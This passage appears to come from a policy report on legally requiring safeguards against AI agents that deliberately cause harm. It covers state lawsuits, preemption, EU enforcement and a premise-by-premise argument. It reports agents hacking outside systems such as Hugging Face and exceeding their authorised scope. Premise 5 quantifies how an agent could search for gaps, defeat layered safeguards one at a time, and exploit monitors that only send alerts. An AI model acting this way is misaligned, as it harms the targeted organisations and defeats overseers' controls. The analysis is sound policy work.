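#### State attorneys general

States have done most of the enforcing in the United States so far. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) observe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI over its chatbot in October did not wait for federal AI rules. They could sue without such rules because every state already has a consumer protection law.

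Penalties can vary by state. Florida sued OpenAI over its chatbot in June and is asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That is four times California's maximum for each defendant. Judges in different states could also order OpenAI to change the same product in incompatible ways.

California has a conflict of interest. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money has helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but California depends so heavily on the two companies that it may hesitate to impose a penalty that could drive one of them away.

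A federal agency would be less exposed to that threat, because a developer can leave California much more easily than it can leave the United States. It could also draw on classified information about cyberattacks and hire specialists whom few states could afford. But one reluctant administration could stop enforcement nationwide, whereas 50 attorneys general are unlikely to lose interest at the same time. A federal agency would also need a statute to enforce, since the White House accord is voluntary.

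In January, Democrats will take over congressional committees and the power to issue subpoenas, which will give Congress another way to get information. Lau and colleagues write that Democrats have signalled their oversight will include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee can publish what it learns about undisclosed incidents, but it can't fine anyone for them.

#### Preemption

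The rival versions of the FRONTIER Act would leave states with different amounts of authority. If the original bill had been law when California's November report appeared, the state could not have shortened its reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. Trahan's reworked version would probably allow the shorter deadline because it sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. It would also expand incident reporting.

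A federal floor displaces only less stringent state laws, which can be hard to identify when laws differ in several respects. For example, a federal law might require reports of every loss of control within 15 days, while a state law requires reports within 48 hours but only when somebody was hurt. The state law would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time, and Congress would save years of litigation by specifying which.

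A preemption clause might also affect suits like Bonta's, even though they rest on general laws. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court barred a woman from suing Honda for leaving an airbag out of her car, because federal safety rules had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints. It did so even though the statute authorizing those rules preserved ordinary liability claims. If a federal agency approved several ways of isolating a test environment, OpenAI could argue that a state judge can't require a particular one. A legislature that wants to keep state suits as a backstop should therefore make clear that federal standards are a minimum.

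The Trump administration has also acted without waiting for Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

#### The European Commission

In the EU, the Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine their developers. It can also demand documents, examine a model and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a developer only for acting intentionally or negligently, so here too the model's own state of mind is not part of the test.

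The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover for withholding information, the same maximum as for breaking the underlying rules. If a company answers Bonta's subpoena with blog posts, he has to ask a court to enforce it. The power to fine companies for withholding information may be the most useful one on the list for a regulator that doesn't know how many incidents there were.

The act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission might have had trouble acting on an attack by an unreleased model like OpenAI's. Enforcement also tends to be slow. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a first fine, €120 million, two years later. At that pace, a case opened on the first day of the Commission's new powers would end in the summer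 of 2028.

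## The argument for a requirement, premise by premise

Enforcement would be slow and would miss some violations, so a requirement needs a good case behind it. The case for one aimed at deliberate harm has five premises:

1. AI systems can do serious harm that no person directed.
2. Developers left alone will protect the public too little.
3. Existing liability law comes too late or compensates too little.
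4. A requirement would reduce the risk by more than it costs.
5. Deliberate harm deserves its own rule.

Someone who accepts everything except premise 5 would still want an AI safety law, but would not single out deliberate harm in it.

### Premise 1: AI systems can do serious harm that no person directed

Sceptics can point out that nearly all the evidence comes from hacking tests whose operators had switched off safety filters or misjudged how well they had contained the agents. On this view, the incidents of 2026 are a reason to set up tests properly but are only weak evidence about products.

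Those mistakes explain how the agents could reach real targets, but not why they attacked them. Customers make configuration mistakes too, and many give their agents internet access on purpose. The agent that publicly attacked a matplotlib maintainer was in ordinary use, although it did much less damage than the agents in the tests.

There is also a plausible mechanism. In his 2023 *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee, Stuart Russell pointed out that language models learn by imitating human writing, and that people write to achieve things, such as persuading a reader or making a sale. A model may therefore learn to pursue such goals itself when something in a conversation triggers them, and Russell warned that nobody could find out which goals it had learned. The agents that investigators examined in 2026 mostly pursued the task they had been given instead, but by means that nobody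 had authorised. That is enough to support this premise, which doesn't require a model to have goals of its own.

The word "serious" is harder to defend. The break-ins were serious for the companies involved, but nobody died. Much of the public argument is about far worse outcomes. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that companies are building a technology that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say we cannot control". The Associated Press reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. WLRN reports that President Trump calls the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

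Amodei's figure is a personal estimate, and it doesn't separate harm that AI systems choose to do from harm that people use them to do. Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This warning is weak evidence too, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to avoid being sued for leaving one out.

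But one can reject the forecasts of catastrophe and still accept the premise. Trump himself signed the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies commit to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". So the premise is still a prediction about mass casualties, but it describes cyberattacks that have already happened.

### Premise 2: Developers left alone will protect the public too little

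Companies have good reasons to protect their customers, who can switch to a competitor. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, describes three lines of defence against AI risks: first market forces and developers' ethics, then existing law, then new legislation. Tao thinks the market has handled the security of AI products fairly well, because few people will use an insecure one. The market works less well when safety doesn't serve the interests of both developers and customers. Hugging Face was a bystander in OpenAI's test and could not have protected itself by choosing another supplier.

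#### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Competition can also lead a company to abandon its safety commitments. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. The new version drops that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The new version also says that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

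In a made-up example, laboratories A and B each decide whether to pause a risky project. The table gives the value of each outcome in billions of dollars, after subtracting each laboratory's share of the risk.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A continues | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Each laboratory is $2 billion better off if it continues, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get $5 billion each, although each would get $8 billion if both paused. If only A promises to pause, it just loses money. If the law imposed a $3 billion fine on any laboratory that continued, each would do better to pause, whatever the other did. If Kaplan's account is right, Anthropic's retreat is a reason to have a law, because even a company that wants to pause can't afford to do so alone.

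In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that people relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them made it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other later.

#### The White House accord

The accord is the Trump administration's main alternative to a statute. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

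Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing. The accord also names no common auditor and no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could hire a lenient auditor, agree on an easy test and truthfully say it had complied. A company that falsely said it had complied might face a claim for misleading the public, like California's against OpenAI, so the accord could have some indirect legal force.

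The people involved disagree about what they achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. The text leaves open whether its steps should later become law.

#### Companies that slowed down without an order

Developers have also done more than this premise might suggest. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for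 several weeks in the summer. On 30 November, it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why voluntary action might spread. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Some evidence supports it, since even thezvi credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write safety frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law.

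Companies also meet some of their voluntary targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a deadline of January 2027 for building an internal method to find ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic says it finished in October.

These steps were expensive, and they show that developers sometimes act without being forced. But the summer pauses came after the break-ins. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's November pause covers general release, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI had not released. A company can also end its own pause or rewrite its own target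 at any time.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough either. His November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. The premise is more defensible if it means that the protection developers provide varies with competition and with how recently something went wrong. Saying that they neglect safety altogether would be too strong.

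### Premise 3: Existing liability law comes too late or compensates too little

People who suffer harm from an AI system can already sue. When Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2025 to let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations, he said that people who build or use AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. Judges could adapt those laws to AI agents by holding companies to a standard of reasonableness, as Ayres and Balkin propose.

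One advantage of liability is that courts examine harm that has already occurred, so they don't have to predict what next year's models will do. Such predictions often fail. Russell told the Senate that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Leo Szilard worked out the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. Russell used the story to argue that governments should prepare early, but it also shows the risk of writing statutes around a forecast.

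In a 1984 article, the legal economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their risks much better than officials do, which is true of AI laboratories. It works badly when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

#### Harm too large to pay for

Suppose a laboratory's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the laboratory is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. Since the laboratory can't lose more than it has, its expected liability is only $50 million. A precaution that removes the danger for $200 million a year would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost shareholders more than the liability it saves them.

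Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants tort law to deal with catastrophic AI risk, has proposed that when a smaller accident reveals the same danger, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened. In this example, $950 million of expected harm a year goes unpaid. If a smaller accident reveals the danger once every ten years, the court would have to add $9.5 billion each time to make up the difference.

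In theory, this would give the laboratory the right incentive. But the court would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that has never happened, so liability would lose the advantage of not needing a forecast. Judges also usually tie punitive damages to the defendant's misconduct and the plaintiff's actual loss. An appeals court would probably reduce or overturn an award of $9.5 billion for a break-in that cost $10 million to repair.

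#### Victims who can't or don't sue

A victim has to know about the harm and who caused it. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Hugging Face didn't know for a week whose agents had attacked it.

Even victims who know may have no claim. American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence to people who lost only money. After a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved away for months and local shops lost their customers. California's supreme court held in 2019 that the shops couldn't recover those losses from the gas company. If an agent disabled a payments network for a week, thousands of businesses might also be unable to recover their losses.

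Timing is a simpler problem, because damages awarded after a death cannot undo it. Governor Gavin Newsom accepted this even in his message vetoing California's SB 1047, where he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

This premise is therefore strongest for very large harms and for harms that victims can't trace. It is weaker for cases like the chatbot suits, where families know whom to blame and OpenAI can afford to pay. Liability also covers dangers that no regulator thought of, which is a reason to keep it alongside any new requirement.

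### Premise 4: A requirement would reduce the risk by more than it costs

If *p*₀ is the yearly chance of a disaster without the requirement, *p*₁ the chance with it, *L* the damage and *C* the yearly cost of the requirement, the premise says that

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a requirement cost the industry $1 billion a year in testing, audits and staff, and cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 3% to 1%. It would prevent an average of $2 billion in damage a year, so it would be worth having. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and a requirement would have other costs too.

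#### Delay

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", which the administration said holds back economic growth, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Delay can easily be the largest cost. If each year's new model is worth $36 billion a year more to its users than the last one, delaying its release by 30 days costs them about $3 billion. That would raise the total cost in the example to $4 billion, twice the benefit.

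A legislature can reduce this delay by having outsiders test a model while the developer is still training it. It can also start with duties that cause no delay, such as isolating test computers and reporting incidents. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures of roughly this type, which should be worth having even if the danger is smaller than people fear. They first evaluate an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to slow frontier development.

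Some people want the delay. Amodei thinks developers need to slow down enough to steer safely, though he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Sanders wants to pause advanced development. They see a slower pace as partly a benefit because it gives software maintainers and hospitals more time to prepare for each new model.

#### Competition with China

Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Amodei shares some of this concern and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants to combine a slower pace with chip export controls and safety talks with China.

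The argument has some force against a long pause by one country. If American laboratories are eight months ahead and a law stops them for a year, they could end up four months behind. A 30-day review would shorten that lead by only one month in total, if later reviews run alongside training. Many guardrails hardly affect the lead, and better security can protect it, because a rival that steals a model's weights catches up at once.

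The objection also assumes that a country benefits from having the more capable model even if it is unreliable, but the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked were American. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Amodei notes that the two governments are also cooperating a little, and he welcomes their new hotline for reporting AI incidents.

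#### Rules that favour the companies that help write them

Large companies can often absorb the cost of regulation better than small ones. A $10 million yearly audit would take 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $20 billion a year, but 20% if it earns $50 million.

Large companies also have better access to officials. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting in August at which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed how the government should regulate frontier models. Smaller laboratories were understandably unhappy that the rulebook was private, since they can't object to clauses they haven't seen.

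Developers also tend to propose rules that resemble what they already do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going beyond California and New York law by requiring regular risk reports, which Anthropic had committed to publishing a few months earlier. The rule would cost Anthropic almost nothing extra, while a competitor would have to set up a new team. But a practice that one company already follows is probably feasible for others.

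The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint for regulation reads like a list of duties but depends on steps it doesn't spell out. A law with that defect could, for example, require independent evaluations before there were enough qualified evaluators. The few companies that had already hired the best ones would have an advantage.

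Trump makes nearly the opposite objection. When several AI leaders called for a slower pace in September, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule is unlikely to both bankrupt the largest companies and protect them from competition, so critics of a particular bill need to say which effect they expect.

The usual answer to the worry about small firms is to exempt companies below a threshold. A $10 million audit adds little to the costs of a company that spends enough to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. But a threshold can't prevent the largest companies from shaping the standards for every company above it. To prevent that, the government would have to publish draft standards and listen to companies that didn't help write them.

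#### Free speech

A requirement that limits what a model may write could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Legal scholars disagree about how far the amendment covers AI output. In a 2023 article, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that it generally does, because the people who create a program and the people who read its answers both have rights at stake. Peter Salib has argued that AI output is not protected speech, since it doesn't communicate what any person meant to say.

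The disagreement matters most for chatbots. A law that forbade a model to discuss suicide would restrict what people can read, and a court might strike it down if Volokh and his co-authors are right. A court would be much less likely to strike down a law against agents breaking into servers. An agent attacks a server by writing text, but people also commit fraud and extortion with words, and the Constitution lets governments punish those crimes.

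Reporting duties also carry some legal risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could similarly challenge a duty to publish its opinions about catastrophic risk. A duty to report facts to a regulator, such as when an agent escaped and how many servers it reached, would be easier to defend.

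#### Government power over models

A government that can require guardrails may also want the power to remove them. In February 2026, before the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company a deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have given the military more authority over its products, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

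In June a presidential memorandum directed agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without prior approval. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as protection for the troops. Read literally, the directive could also require a developer who found a dangerous fault in such a system to get permission before fixing it.

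Supporters of a requirement can reply that the government asserted these powers without any AI safety statute, so rejecting a statute wouldn't remove them. A statute might even limit those powers by specifying when an official may interfere with a model and letting the company go to court. Amodei, whose company the Pentagon threatened, still wants mandatory testing, and the headline of Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) sums up his position in June.

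The objection is still serious for emergency shutdown powers, which officials could abuse, but it is much weaker against a duty to isolate test computers.

### Premise 5: Deliberate harm deserves its own rule

An agent that pursues a goal can search for a gap in its safeguards, whereas a random fault can only hit the gap by luck. Suppose a safeguard fails against one action in 10,000. If a malfunction causes one random action a day, the safeguard will fail about once in 27 years. An agent that tries two different actions a minute will find the gap in about three and a half days on average.

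A second safeguard can help less against an agent than against random faults. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, a random fault gets past both once in 10,000. But an agent may be able to get past one, keep its position and then work on the other. It would need about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in total, which would take 100 minutes at two attempts a minute. Methods built for random faults would therefore badly understate the risk from such an agent.

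The calculation also suggests that stopping the agent automatically would be a better guardrail. Suppose a monitor catches half of all attempts on the original safeguard and stops the agent the first time it catches one. The agent then has only about a one in 5,000 chance of finding the gap before the monitor stops it. A monitor that only sends an alert, as OpenAI's did on 20 September, gives the agent time to keep searching. A rule about deliberate harm could require an automatic stop and tests in which the agent has a reason to look for a way around the safeguards.

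The argument doesn't require AI to be conscious. Russell told the Senate that the danger is competence, just as a more competent chess program beats a human player whether or not it feels anything.

#### The case for a rule about harm alone

Accidents and misuse may hurt many more people than agents that choose harm. Tao gives the example of cars, which killed 40,990 people in the United States in 2023, more than the number of American soldiers who died in the Korean War, though few drivers wanted to kill anyone. Cruz's interest in catastrophic biological or nuclear risks is largely about misuse. A legislature with limited time might save more lives by dealing with accidents and misuse first.

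A rule about harm alone would also be simpler to apply. If a company's agent deleted a hospital's records, a regulator could fine the company without finding out whether the agent had misread a command or was hiding evidence. That would avoid the disputes about functional intent, replays and unreliable written reasoning. The legal scholar in Homeland Security Newswire would organise the law this way, starting from protected interests such as privacy and safety.

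These are good reasons not to make intent a condition of liability. Hospital patients are no better off if the agent that deleted their records did so by mistake, and a company shouldn't pay less because its agent didn't intend the harm.

They are weaker as reasons to test for both dangers in the same way. Banks have separate defences against clerical errors and embezzlement, because an embezzler looks for the transactions that nobody checks. Similarly, a law could make AI developers answer for both kinds of harm and add specific duties for agents that may search for gaps in the checks. The fifth premise is convincing as an argument for a separate standard for testing and monitoring, but much less so as an argument for a separate offence.

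### What the public wants

Supporters of a requirement often cite opinion polls. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

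In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important that the government's approach to AI keep it under human control, with similar shares in both parties. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The poll, which has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, is good evidence that most Americans were worried. It isn't evidence that they are right about the danger, which is a question for investigators and engineers. People who want human control don't necessarily support a particular law, since Trump and Sanders could each say that his own proposal, an accord and a ban respectively, serves that goal. The interviews also took place during a run of news about escaped agents, and opinion may change.

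Polls are more relevant to premise 4, because weighing safety against growth or national rivalry is partly a matter of values. But the answers depend on the question asked. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China, and that very few wanted to stop development completely. People who prefer caution to speed may still want the country to stay ahead of China.

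The CBS poll is also relevant to premise 5. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. Voters in the Fox poll split almost evenly between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), while 11% chose the president. In May 2026, two thirds of Americans told CBS News (2026) that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that people use AI appropriately. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they trusted neither.
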